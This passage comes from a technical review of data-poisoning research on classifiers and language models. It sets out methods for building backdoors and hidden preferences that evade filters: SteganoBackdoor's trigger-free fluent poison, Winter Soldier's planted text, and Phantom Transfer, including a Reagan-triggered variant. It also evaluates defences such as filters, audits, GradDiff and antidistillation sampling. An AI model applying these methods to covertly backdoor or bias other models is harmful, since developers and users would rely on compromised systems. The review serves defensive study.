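Koh, Steinhardt and Liang turned to a wider range of filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). These included detectors that flag examples far from their nearest neighbours, examples with a high training loss, and examples that do not fit the main directions in which the data vary. The attacks approximate the nested problem in three ways:

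- **Influence functions** estimate how the trained parameters would shift if the attacker moved a poisoned example slightly. The attacker makes many such moves.
- **Minimax duality** alternates between the worst accepted example and the model, as in the 2017 attack.
- **The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions** are equations that hold where a constrained optimisation ends. The attacker picks a bad model in advance and looks for poison that makes the equations true for it, so that training should end there.

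Poison amounting to 3% of the data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. Older attacks that weren't designed to evade the filters failed against them. Koh and colleagues concentrated the poison on a few distinct points, which helps against a nearest-neighbour detector because identical poisoned examples are each other's neighbours. A pipeline that removes duplicates would make this tactic harder to use.

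### Edits chosen by influence

The previous section used influence functions to trace a behaviour back to training examples. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, ran the calculation in the other direction, to find out how to alter existing training examples so that a chosen behaviour appears. In the notation of that section, adding a small edit δ to a training example z changes the behaviour φ by about

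−(1/n) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ M δ,

where n is the number of training examples and M describes how the gradient of the loss on z changes when z itself changes. Everything in front of δ comes down to a list of numbers, one for each pixel, which estimate how much a change to that pixel would help. The attacker then makes the most helpful edit within a size limit, without a new training run for every candidate.

The researchers trained a small image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each attack, they chose one test image and one target class, edited the 100 training images whose influence was most useful to the attack, and reran the last of ten training passes. They left the labels unchanged, and the paper describes the edits as imperceptible.

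The probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 attacks, by 23 percentage points on average. The target was the model's top prediction in 10% of attacks before the edit and 37% after. The starting figure was 10% because the researchers paired each of 200 images with all ten classes, one of which the model already predicted. Of the other 1,800 attacks, 547 (about 30%) changed the prediction to the target.

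Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits matters. Replacing the 100 images with copies of the test image under the wrong label worked better than the edits, but is much easier to notice. The effect of the edits shrank when the model repeated more of its training and carried over only weakly to a classifier with a different design. An attacker who can't predict how the developer will train the model therefore has much less to gain than the 37% suggests.

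Text was harder to poison this way than images, because a token can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Rosser and colleagues pretrained a language model with 8 million parameters on 2.12 million children's stories and tried to make it predict one animal's name where another belonged by editing 100 of the 64,000 stories in the last part of training. The method replaced about 19 tokens in each edited story, or a tenth of the text. The probability of the target animal usually rose, but the top prediction changed at only about 0.1% of positions.

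In an experiment with simple ciphers, the method mostly strengthened tendencies the model already had, and it had little effect on a confident model. The experiment also directly altered the model's internal representation of each token, which nobody can do by publishing text.

Rosser and colleagues suggest that such edits could get past perplexity and toxicity filters because they do not have to resemble the target behaviour, but they did not test any filters. The one edited story they print starts with several nonsensical sentences, so a perplexity filter would probably work well against the current text version of the attack.

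### Planted text that never contains the secret

In *Winter Soldier*, the data owner wants to know whether a model was trained on her texts. Publishing her secret prompt followed by the secret response works best, but a developer can stop a model from repeating its training text word for word. She therefore looks for other text that has the same effect on the model.

If two texts have gradients that point the same way, a training step on either one moves the model in the same direction. The owner uses her own trained model to compute the gradient of the loss on the secret response, then searches for a passage whose gradient has the highest cosine similarity to it (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated). The passage never contains the secret response, so searching the corpus for the secret would find nothing.

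Her test of a suspect model, described in the section on statistical tests, counts how many tokens of the secret response appear among the model's top predictions. Suppose t of the response's m tokens are among the ℓ most probable at their positions, and the vocabulary has V tokens. The p-value is

Σ (m choose j) (ℓ/V)ʲ (1 − ℓ/V)^(m−j), summed over j from t to m.

The p-value is the binomial probability of at least t matches by chance. It is exact for any model that never saw the planted text, however good the model is, because the response tokens were drawn independently and at random from the vocabulary. A very low p-value shows that the model learned from the planted text, though possibly from someone else's copy.

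The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were planted. With four secrets of five tokens each, the p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁵. An existing test for signs that a model has seen particular texts gave a p-value of 0.02 on 1,000 ordinary training texts. The planted text had no clear effect on benchmark scores. Planted text made with one model also worked on models of other sizes, and text made with a larger model was more effective on a small one than text made with a model of the same size. All of the models shared a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and nobody has shown that the method works without knowing the tokenizer.

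The owner sacrifices readability, because the planted passages are strings of loosely related words. A standard quality classifier marked every one as low quality. *Winter Soldier* also recommends a perplexity filter, but the evidence for it is unclear. The paper reports an average perplexity of 8.6 for the planted text and gives no figure for clean text. A perplexity of 8.6 would be low even for ordinary prose, so the number may be the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which would then be about 5,400. Even without the perplexity figure, the classifier result shows that this poison would not get through a strict web pipeline.

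### Fluent poison without the trigger

Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, tried to keep the poison readable as well as free of its trigger. Their attacker supplies training data to a company and wants a text classifier to give a chosen label whenever a particular name or phrase appears. The search begins with a text that contains the trigger and has the wrong label, and replaces its words one at a time to lower a score:

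score = −(effect on the backdoor) + λ₁ × (perplexity penalty) + λ₂ × (overlap penalty).

An example's effect is how much a single training step on it raises the model's confidence in the attacker's label on other texts that contain the trigger. The perplexity penalty stays near zero until the text becomes less predictable than a set limit, then rises steeply. The overlap penalty works the same way for words whose vectors resemble those of the trigger. The finished text reads as a fluent sentence on another subject, and no single word in it is responsible for the backdoor.

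Xue and colleagues tested 20 combinations of trigger, model and dataset, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each attack used 50 poisoned examples, or 0.07% of one dataset and 0.4% of the other. They then ran five filters, removed any poison that a filter flagged, and trained again. The table gives median success rates.

| Poison | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the trigger | 98% | 16% |
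| Trigger removed, fluency ignored (a 2021 method) | 70% | 32% |
| Trigger removed, text kept fluent | 93% | 77% |

The paper also counts how many of the 50 examples got through in each of four settings. When the text was fluent but contained the trigger, 3 to 13 did. With the overlap penalty but no control on fluency, 4 to 13 did, and with the complete method, 36 to 45 did. The attacker evidently needs both the overlap penalty and the control on fluency.

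One filter was the word-deletion method described earlier. Three others look for predictions that stay unusually stable, or change unusually often, when the defender alters the text. The fifth looks for words to which the model is unusually sensitive. These last four can find poisoned text that activates the backdoor, but the poisoned training text here doesn't activate it because it doesn't contain the trigger.

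In those four settings, the filters caught between 10% and 28% of the poison, which may be little better than chance. Four of the filters used thresholds that flag 5% of clean data, and if they were independent, they would together flag about 19% of clean data. The experiment also put every wrongly flagged clean example back into the training set, which a real defender could not do.

The attack also needs fewer poisoned examples than five other attacks designed to be hard to detect. To reach 99% success, it needed 60 to 90 on two of the tasks and 750 to 780 on a third, classifying news articles. The other attacks needed between 70 and 21,200, and the closest on each task needed 1.2 to 2 times as many as this one. Accuracy on clean text fell by less than one percentage point.

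Poison made for one model usually failed on another, with success rates of 4% to 11%. Xue and colleagues attribute this to differences between tokenizers, but their results don't quite fit that explanation. The attack also failed to transfer between the base and large versions of RoBERTa, a text classifier, even though they share a tokenizer. It did transfer between two sizes of Qwen1.5, and to a separately fine-tuned copy of the same RoBERTa model. An attacker probably needs to know which model the company will fine-tune, but companies often tell their data suppliers this.

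### One token in thousands of examples

An attack can also make tiny edits to a large part of the dataset. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added a single token, such as a date, a country's name or a piece of web markup, to between 25% and 100% of the training examples in one class, and left the labels correct. This takes no optimisation, so it is a useful comparison for the attacks that do.

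The researchers fine-tuned models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. When every training example of one class of film reviews contained a date, the model assigned about 98% of test reviews with a date to that class, regardless of their other content. Ordinary fine-tuning was vulnerable too. The smallest share they tested was 25% of one class, or about 3,100 of the 25,000 reviews. That is 62 times as many as the 50 examples in the attack by Xue and colleagues.

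Grammar checkers hardly helped, leaving the added word in place about 70% to 95% of the time, because they correct errors and a stray name looks like content rather than a mistake.

Having a language model paraphrase the training data had a larger effect, cutting the attack's success rate from 50.1% to 18.8% in one experiment. What remained may be mostly ordinary mistakes, because the same kind of classifier mislabelled about 20% of reviews without any attack. The rate also stayed near 20% whether the paraphrase kept 3% or 21% of the added tokens, which is hard to explain if those tokens caused the errors.

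Other words survived much better. Paraphrasing models tended to remove markup, but they often worked names into the sentence. In one case, a country's name had been added to the end of a review, and the paraphrase made that country the subject of the film. In eight set-ups where the paraphrase kept more than 75% of the added words, the attack succeeded 62% to 85% of the time. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, an abstract about the same attack, calls paraphrasing a partial defence against easy cases. Paraphrasing can also damage the data. Training on paraphrased reviews lowered one model's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 79% to 59%, but made almost no difference to another's.

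Mateos Salles and colleagues propose two detectors. One trains a model and compares how widely it spreads its attention over the words of each class. In their examples, attention on the poisoned class had less than 95% of the entropy (a measure of spread) of attention on the clean class. The other needs no training. It measures how uncertain the label remains once a given word is known to be in the text:

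H(label | word) = −Σ p(label | word) log₂ p(label | word).

With two equally common classes, an uninformative word has a label entropy of 1 bit. A word that appears in 3,125 positive reviews and 40 negative ones has a label entropy of 0.1 bits. Almost no word in the clean datasets had such a low value, so the measure looks promising for detecting poisoned data. But if every poisoned review contains a different date, no single date appears often enough to stand out, so the defender has to think of counting all dates together.

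### Checks that the experiments left out

| Attack | What stays small | What the attacker gives up | Defences tested | Obvious check not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues; Koh and colleagues | Count (3%) and distance from normal data | Readable text | Outlier filters | A language model's perplexity |
| Rosser and colleagues | Count (100 images) and edit size | A lasting effect | None | Comparison with the original files |
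| *Winter Soldier* | Share of tokens (under 0.005%) | Fluency | Quality classifier, perplexity | Removal of duplicates |
| Xue and colleagues | Count (50), perplexity and overlap with the trigger | Use against other models | Five text filters | Whether labels match the text |
| Mateos Salles and colleagues | Edit size (one token) | A low count | Grammar checkers, paraphrasing | Word counts used as a filter |

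Comparing content hashes would reveal the edited images, but only if somebody had recorded the hashes before the attack. The passages in *Winter Soldier* appeared in the corpus more than once, so removing duplicates would reduce the amount of poisoned text, but the owner could generate more passages.

The missing label check is the most serious omission, because the poison made by Xue and colleagues starts from texts that plainly contradict their labels, such as a hostile review marked positive. A match between text and label does not raise the score. If the contradiction survives the editing, a person or an LLM judge could spot it without knowing the trigger. High training loss early in fine-tuning might also expose it, as it did for half of the poison in the experiment by Wan and colleagues.

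Their perplexity limit may also make the poison detectable. The paper sets it at the 10th percentile of clean text, so poison that stays below it is more predictable than about nine in ten clean examples. A filter that flags only high perplexity will pass all of this poison, but one that also flags unusually low perplexity might catch some of it.

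## Poison spread over examples that each look harmless

The fluent poison that Xue and colleagues made probably still has a visible fault, because each text contradicts its label. Other poison has no fault in any single example. Suppose the prankster instructs a chatbot to love nutmeg, has it answer thousands of ordinary cooking questions, and deletes every answer that mentions nutmeg or hints at it. The remaining answers are correct and useful, but a recipe assistant trained on them may still start to recommend nutmeg.

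### A preference taught through numbers

Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers to teach a model to answer in German. Their method relies on an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*, which appeared in *Nature* the following April. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, the researchers told GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these sequences named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no such instruction. A student also became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's written reasoning about a set of problems, even though the researchers had kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning.

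Anthropic reports that LLM judges could not reliably detect the trait in the data, and neither could models given examples of the data in their prompts. The researchers also read many examples by hand and did not find it.

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with an argument about gradients, which Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, summarise. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On an input x, the teacher's output changes by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student now takes a small training step towards the teacher's output on x, its parameters move in proportion to

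J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ.

The dot product of this step with Δ is ‖J(x)Δ‖², which is never negative. So whatever x is about, the step never moves the student against the teacher's change, and it usually moves the student partly in the same direction. If Δ made the teacher more likely to name owls, imitating the teacher's numbers tends to make the student more likely to name them too.

The argument does not apply to unrelated models, because their J(x) differ, and Anthropic found that the trait did not pass between models with different base models. The argument also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, but the owl teacher was only given an instruction. For this case, Blank and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Jürß and Liò, argue that the instruction acts like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations, and that fine-tuning builds this direction into the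 student.

### Many slight leanings

In February 2026, Aden-Ali and colleagues published a more general account, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. It starts from the observation that the log-probabilities in a language model are roughly a product of two vectors:

log p(y | s, x) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(x, y).

Here s is an instruction such as "you love owls", x is a question and y is an answer. The vector ψ depends only on the instruction, and φ only on the question and answer. Let v be ψ with the instruction minus ψ without it. The instruction then changes the log-probability of an answer by about v · φ(x, y). Every answer has such a value, even one that has nothing to do with owls. If the values in a dataset are slightly positive on average, the dataset resembles the output of a model given the instruction, and the easiest way for a student model to fit it is to behave as if the instruction were always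 there.

On this account, an attacker doesn't have to write any poison. Aden-Ali and colleagues took a general collection of better and worse answers and kept only the pairs in which the instruction strengthened a model's preference for the better one. According to Jürß and Liò, this selection was enough to give a student model the trait, which also passed weakly between model families. Ankur Moitra, one of the researchers, compares the effect to a Ouija board, where several people rest their hands on a pointer that spells out a message (Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing*).

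Such data can pass every check that looks at one example at a time. Suppose v · φ(x, y) follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on clean answers, and the same distribution with a mean 0.1 higher on poisoned ones. Even a detector that uses the exact v has an AUROC of only 0.53. If it flags 5% of clean answers, it flags 6% of poisoned ones. But the average of 10,000 poisoned answers lies 10 standard errors above the clean average, a gap that would almost never occur by chance.

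The evidence weakens again when poisoned answers are rare. With 250 poisoned answers among 10,000, the average moves by a quarter of a standard error, which is far too small for any test to detect.

In February 2025, Davies and colleagues considered companies that let customers fine-tune a model and check each example they submit. They argued that if every poisoned example is something an honest customer might have submitted, a filter that judges examples separately cannot reject it without rejecting honest data too, because the harmful information lies in the pattern across examples. A filter that is told the pattern can succeed. When Draganov and colleagues reconstructed two of these attacks with harmless questions and gave GPT-5 a full description of the scheme, it removed all the poisoned examples in each test and kept all 1,035 clean ones.

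### Phantom Transfer

Subliminal learning has two drawbacks as an attack. Lists of numbers look odd in a fine-tuning dataset, and the attacker has to know which base model the developer will use. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a blog post, reported a version without these drawbacks. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered open-ended questions with a hidden preference for a subject such as New York City, and models from other families acquired the preference when fine-tuned on those answers. The same researchers developed this into Phantom Transfer, whose control tests appeared in the section on scoring examples.

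Draganov and colleagues imagine a developer who fine-tunes a model to give shorter answers, using data supplied by an attacker. The attacker wants the data to make the model favour a particular target as well. The researchers chose four targets arbitrarily: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. They instructed a teacher model to love the target and be brief, then had it answer questions from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the target, and every answer in which GPT-5.1-mini detected any favourable sentiment in any of three readings.

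The surviving answers look dull. When asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, the pro-UK teacher answered "59°". One of the more revealing answers, a list of things people forget when they plan a party, included "Bin liners", which an American would call trash bags.

The researchers measured success by asking each student 50 variants of "Name your favourite ..." and counting how often it named the target. Students trained on clean answers almost never named it. Four students (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B) learned the preference in nearly every combination of teacher and target. GPT-4.1, trained on nine tenths of the data from the Gemma teacher, named Reagan 80% of the time, Catholicism 64%, the UK 50% and Stalin 33%.

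The strength of the attack is hard to predict. In three more student models, its success rate for Reagan ranged from 6% to 96%, and the model with the highest rate for Reagan had the lowest for Catholicism, at 12%. GPT-4.1 failed as a teacher for Stalin, perhaps because its safety training kept it from adopting the persona. In a test with 30 public figures, the attack worked for a larger share of them as the student model's size increased from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

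### What eleven defences left

Draganov and colleagues applied eleven data-level defences, including a control that deletes a random tenth of the data. The word-frequency filter and the LLM judge each came in a basic version and an "oracle" version that used information no real defender would have. The oracle word filter compared the poison with clean answers from the same teacher. The oracle judge was told the target, method and teacher, and was given examples of what to look for. Another defence had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer.

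The other five methods were activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE, isolation forest and a classifier trained on real poison for all four targets. Isolation forest flags points that take only a few random cuts to separate from the rest.

The same filters did well on easier data, including the made-up trigger word described earlier. The oracle versions of both filters caught every example in a dataset of facts about Hitler that gives a model his persona, with at most 0.07% false alarms. The oracle judge also caught all the examples about Israeli dishes that the word filter missed.

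On Phantom Transfer, no version of either filter caught more than 5.8% of the poison. The basic judge caught between 0.1% and 1.2%, even though it had flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. It probably caught so little because the attackers had already used the same language model to remove suspicious answers, which any attacker with access to a similar judge could do.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the data that each defence left.

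| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | UK | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Word frequency, basic | 84% | 72% | 36% | 59% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 84% | 68% | 34% | 57% |
| LLM judge, basic | 62% | 74% | 34% | 47% |
| LLM judge, oracle | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Paraphrasing | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
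| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 50% | 32% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

With only 50 questions per measurement, differences of ten percentage points mean little. Paraphrasing cut the average for this student from about 60% to 33%, which is more than marginal, though Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from both paraphrasing and the oracle judge that way. For GPT-4.1, the average fell less, from 57% to 39%. Paraphrasing still left a strong preference for most targets, so the poison cannot lie entirely in the exact wording.

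The other rows are weaker evidence about the detectors than they seem, because these datasets were entirely poison. A filter that deletes some examples leaves a smaller dataset that is still entirely poison. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE look for a minority that differs from the rest, and here there was no clean majority. The researchers also took representations from a separate sentence-embedding model instead of one trained on the suspect data. The experiments with handwritten digits showed that training on the suspect data can be what separates poison from clean data.

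Other research suggests that deleting the obvious examples is not enough. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), student models learned from teacher models with planted quirks such as flattery. The quirk appeared in anywhere from about 0.01% to over 80% of the training examples. When the researchers removed every example that an LLM judge had flagged, the students admitted to the quirk about as often as before.

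### Questioning the trained model

A developer who cannot find the poison can still ask the finished model about its preferences. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit:

- **Direct questioning** asks things like "What's your favourite thing?", and GPT-5 judges whether something is off in the answers.
- **Pre-fill audits** put the start of a sentence in the model's mouth, such as "My loyalty is to", and let it finish.
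- **Petri**, an automated tool, has one language model interrogate the suspect over several turns and another judge the conversation.

Direct questioning raised an alarm in every evaluation of the plain attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model, so a single alarm is only modest evidence of poisoning. It also succeeded partly by luck, because the attack gave the model a favourite thing and the auditors asked about favourites. Pre-fill audits gave mixed results, and Petri hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

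The researchers then made the preference depend on a trigger. They gave some of the questions a faint pro-Reagan slant and paired them with answers from a pro-Catholic teacher. These made up half of the 50,000 examples, and the rest were clean. The trained students named Catholicism more often when the prompt mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. Mentioning the United States had a weaker effect in the same direction. Neither the oracle judge nor paraphrasing stopped this attack. The judge's failure is more informative here, because this dataset had a clean half that a good filter could have kept. The attack worked much less well in reverse, with Catholicism as the intended trigger for praise of Reagan.

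Direct questioning and pre-fill audits did substantially worse on the backdoored models. An auditor who doesn't mention Reagan sees mostly ordinary answers and has no reason to ask about Reagan rather than any other subject.

A model's weights may reveal a trait that its answers do not. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a "weight lens", which ranks words by how strongly fine-tuning's change to the weights points along each word's representation. It needs the base model but none of the training data. The researchers used it to rank 12,688 English words for 30 student models covering six traits, and could identify nearly every student's trait. These students had learned from number sequences, so the test does not show whether the lens would find Phantom Transfer or a preference that depends on a trigger.

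### The price of staying inconspicuous

Phantom Transfer is hard to spot, but it uses a lot of poisoned data. Unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents, it depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. For a student model trained to favour Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned answers mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, and poison made up 40% of both datasets.

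If the same share of poison were needed for a dataset as large as Tulu 3, the attacker would have to supply about 376,000 examples. Nobody has tested whether that share is needed at that size, and the experiments on the share of poison used only 5,000 to 10,000 examples. They also used the plain attack, so they do not show whether the backdoored version, which used 50% poison, could work with less.

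The effect also depends on how open-ended the questions are. Five thousand poisoned answers to open-ended questions produced the target in more than half of responses, while the same number of answers to moderately open questions produced it in less than a fifth. The teacher has many more choices when writing a story than when adding numbers, so its preference has more chances to affect the text.

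The follow-up post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that a half-and-half mixture of poisoned answers to open-ended questions and clean answers had no effect, but that the attack worked when poisoned answers to constrained questions replaced the clean half. This may be because even the constrained answers carry a little poison. A reader of the post suggested instead that they are neutral and that the clean answers had been counteracting the preference.

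The developer's training method also affects the result. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the original effect depends on LoRA. A post cited in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) argues instead that the effect occurs however many weights LoRA adds, given enough data and the right learning rate.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested Phantom Transfer with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights. Full fine-tuning transferred less of the preference than LoRA did at every learning rate tested. Clean answers weakened the attack under both methods. Developers with enough compute for full fine-tuning may therefore be safer using it, although some of these results come from a single training run.

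An outsider who can slip a few examples into a large dataset gains little from this attack. It is more dangerous to a developer who takes most of a dataset from one source, as developers do when they train a student model on a teacher model's answers. There may not even be an attacker. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda cite work in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from teacher to student after researchers had filtered out the obvious examples.

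### Naming the planted subject from the text

Draganov and colleagues say they do not know what the poison is. Commenters on their earlier blog post suspected a few revealing answers, since the pro-Stalin data were full of phrases about "forging ahead", but the attack survived after the oracle judge removed such answers. The researchers also generated data with a steering vector instead of an instruction. Many of those answers praised the target openly, yet in most settings training on them produced the target or something similar less than 20% of the time. In the follow-up post, the researchers propose testing any explanation by whether it lets somebody recognise a poisoned dataset without knowing the target in advance.

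This is difficult because many existing tools require the defender to already know the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) makes this point about methods for preventing subliminal learning. One of these methods adds the instruction that produces the trait to the training examples, which a defender can't do without knowing the instruction.

Gradients have given mixed results on the original subliminal learning effect. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three gradient-based attribution methods on three models. They identified the responsible data in some settings, but not reliably. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared 512 poisoned number lists with 512 ordinary ones and found no trace of the hidden animal in the model's activations. When the poison was made with a steering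 vector, the gradients pointed towards the animal, but the researchers doubt they could have read the signal without already knowing which direction to check. When the poison was made with an instruction, neither activations nor gradients revealed anything.

Phantom Transfer leaves more evidence in its text, and Jürß and Liò found a simple way to collect it:

1. Turn each answer in the suspect dataset into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a small model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
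2. Have a clean model answer the same question, and subtract the vector of its answer.
3. Average the differences over the whole dataset.
4. List the 20 words or phrases in a vocabulary whose vectors are closest to this average.

Subtraction removes the question's contribution, and averaging removes most of the random variation between answers. Some words have high similarity to almost every dataset, so one version of the method also subtracts each word's average similarity to other datasets.

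Jürß and Liò counted the method as successful when at least one of the 20 words was related to the planted subject. With a clean copy of the attacker's teacher and a vocabulary of several hundred terms, it succeeded for 97% of planted subjects and wrongly matched other subjects 7% of the time. With different models as the reference, it succeeded for 57% and wrongly matched other subjects 11% of the time, because different models also answer in different styles, which hides the planted subject. When the teacher was unknown and the search covered 50,000 common words, the best setting found about 18% of planted subjects.

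The closest words show that each teacher expresses the same preference differently. For the pro-UK data, they included "telly", "bloke" and "Mum" when the teacher was GPT-4.1, and "Antiques", "Vintage" and "Pub" when it was Gemma. The method often finds the right area but not the exact target. It confused Reagan with Stalin and the UK with New York, and data that attack a subject may look much like data that promote it. All the datasets were wholly poisoned and had one target each, so the method has not been tested on the diluted mixtures that a careful attacker might prefer.

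### GradDiff

In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda introduced GradDiff, which identifies the planted trait without a description of it in advance. Two answers to the same question have much of their gradient in common, because training on either one teaches the model about that question. Subtracting one gradient from the other leaves what differs between them, and over thousands of pairs, a small but consistent difference can stand out from random variation. GradDiff expresses the result as latents, which are features of a model's internal computation that come with short descriptions.

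The test used 4,000 poisoned answers for Phantom Transfer's four targets, each paired with a clean answer. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a commentary written by an AI model, gives the descriptions.

| Planted target | What GradDiff found |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | British spelling |
| Catholicism | Devotional language |
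| Reagan | US politics |
| Stalin | Soviet history |

ActDiff, a competing method that by its name compares activations, gave descriptions with a less clear link to the targets.

GradDiff found the right theme in all four cases, but a theme is not enough to identify the poison. "US politics" fits dozens of presidents, and "British spelling" might only mean that the teacher had British settings. Any two sets of answers differ in some way, so a method that lists the largest differences will probably list some for clean data too. All four cases used poisoned data, so they don't show how often GradDiff would raise a false alarm.

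Once the defender knows the trait, the next problem is to remove it. Rosser and colleagues compared ways of choosing which poisoned answers to replace with their clean twins. After they replaced 1% of the answers, the student named the target this often:

| How the answers were chosen | Target named |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| LLM judge | 54% |
| MAGIC, an attribution method | 37% |
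| SwapMagic, their own method | 31% |

If the training set had 4,000 answers, 1% is only 40. Because so few replacements halved the effect, the poison seems to be much less evenly spread than the filters' failures implied. An attacker can also use the same ranking. Replacing half of the answers in a clean dataset with poisoned ones chosen by SwapMagic produced the target 66% of the time, compared with 0% for a random half. Careful selection can therefore offset some clean data, but the attacker in this test still controlled half of the dataset.

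The greatest obstacle to using GradDiff is getting the comparison data. The clean twins came from the same teacher without its hidden instruction, and a developer who suspects a supplier's dataset usually has no such data. Answers from another model are easier to get, but the method of Jürß and Liò was much less accurate with them, and GradDiff may be too. Rosser and colleagues also found their methods slow and expensive to run, and they describe Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically favourable test.

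## Altering a model's outputs without being noticed

So far, the attacker has wanted a developer to train on poisoned data. The owner of a popular model instead wants to keep rivals from training on its answers without permission. If the recipe assistant sells well, a competitor can ask it thousands of questions, train a cheaper model on the answers and skip most of the development work. This copying is a form of distillation, with the company's model as the teacher and the competitor's as the student. The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its final answer, because they show the student how to break a problem into steps.

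The company could respond by poisoning its own answers, so that a student model trained on them learns badly while ordinary customers notice nothing. The defender is then doing the poisoning, while the copier tries to detect it. The copier also gets no clean answers to dilute the poison, and the company doesn't know which model the copier will train.

### Tilting the choice of each token

A language model writes by drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change that distribution to favour tokens that would harm a student:

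1. The company picks a proxy student, a model with parameters θ that stands in for the copier's, and a task to protect, such as maths. The proxy's loss on the task is ℓ(θ).
2. One small training step on a token x would move the proxy's parameters to θ + η∇log p(x; θ), where η is the step size. The harm of x is the resulting change in loss, Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η∇log p(x; θ)) − ℓ(θ).
3. The teacher draws x with probability proportional to exp(log p_T(x)/τ + λΔ(x)). Here p_T is the teacher's own distribution, τ is the usual temperature setting, and λ is the strength of the defence.

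Calculating Δ this way would require a gradient and a full test of the proxy for every token in the vocabulary. But for a small step, Δ(x)/η is close to the dot product ∇ℓ · ∇log p(x; θ), which also describes how log p(x; θ) changes when the parameters move in the direction ∇ℓ. The company can therefore use

Δ̂(x) = [log p(x; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(x; θ)] / ε,

where ε is a small number. It calculates ∇ℓ once and keeps two copies of the proxy, the original and one that is slightly worse at the task. A token gets a bonus if the worse copy finds it more probable.

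Suppose the recipe assistant is scaling down a cake recipe, τ is 1, and only three words can come next.

| | Harm score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "divide" | −1 | 70% | 52% | 29% |
| Probability of "take" | 0 | 25% | 31% | 29% |
| Probability of "perhaps" | 2 | 5% | 17% | 42% |
| Average harm | | −0.60 | −0.19 | 0.55 |
| Perplexity under the original model | | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.8 |

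At λ = 1, the least probable word has become the most probable, and perplexity has nearly tripled.

Of all distributions with the same average harm, the altered one is closest to the original as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the altered distribution makes a word than the original does. At λ = 0.5 the divergence is only 0.12 per word, but it adds up. After 100 such words, a detector that knew both distributions would typically favour the altered one by about 100,000 to 1. A real copier knows neither distribution, and at many positions in a real text the harm scores hardly differ.

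Savani and colleagues protected a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested a student from a different model family than the proxy. The teacher could keep 70% accuracy on maths problems while training on its traces made the student worse than it was before. Raising the temperature, which makes all the teacher's choices more random, harmed the student this way only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

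### Loops, stray words and other languages

The altered traces are often easy to recognise. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) compared traces for 2,470 maths problems with antidistillation sampling (λ = 0.11) and without it. On average, 41% of the tokens in an altered trace were back-to-back repetition, compared with almost none in the originals. The longest run of a single repeated token averaged 282 tokens, and 88% of the altered traces hit the length limit, compared with 51% of the originals. The researchers used an ε of 0.01, a hundred times the value Savani and colleagues recommend, which may have made the repetition worse.

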